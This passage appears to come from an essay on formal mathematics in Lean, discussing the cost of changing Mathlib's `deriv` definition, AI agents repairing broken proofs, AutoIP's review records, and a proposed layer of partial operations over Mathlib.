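Changing `deriv` would be much harder than choosing a better design for a new operation. Many Mathlib theorems rely on `deriv` returning 0 where a function isn't differentiable. This is why Rolle's theorem and the theorem that a function with a positive derivative everywhere is strictly increasing don't need a differentiability hypothesis. If `deriv` returned an optional value, these theorems would need new hypotheses or new wording, and every project that uses them would need to be updated.

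For the Moore–Penrose inverse alone, the repair took agents several hours of computing time, in a library far smaller than Mathlib. Agents could probably repair most broken proofs in Mathlib too, but nobody has estimated how much computing time they would need. Some proofs that depend on Mathlib are enormous. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is too long for any human to digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People would therefore depend on agents to move it to new definitions.

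Most of the work is in reading the theorems. AutoIP records who has compared each formal statement with its informal version, and the record expires when a definition the statement depends on changes. By that standard, changing the definition of `deriv` would require someone to reread every theorem that mentions derivatives. AutoIP's developers had so far read 25 of the 51 theorems that the library states in Lean.

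Keeping two definitions side by side avoids the rereading but creates other work. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* describes the same problem with badly chosen definitions, where later users have to compare the version they have with the version they need and transfer every relevant theorem from one to the other.

Kudryashov suggested in Inoue's thread that this transfer could be automatic. He described a separate library on top of Mathlib in which operations are partial and equations have their classroom meaning. A tactic would turn each statement into an ordinary Mathlib one for the proof. Existing users would not have to change anything. In 2025 he thought almost any project to formalize a nice theorem would be a better use of someone's time, but that objection is weaker now that agents could do much of the work. Lean would check each conversion, so a reader would only need to understand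 the partial statement and the definitions it uses.
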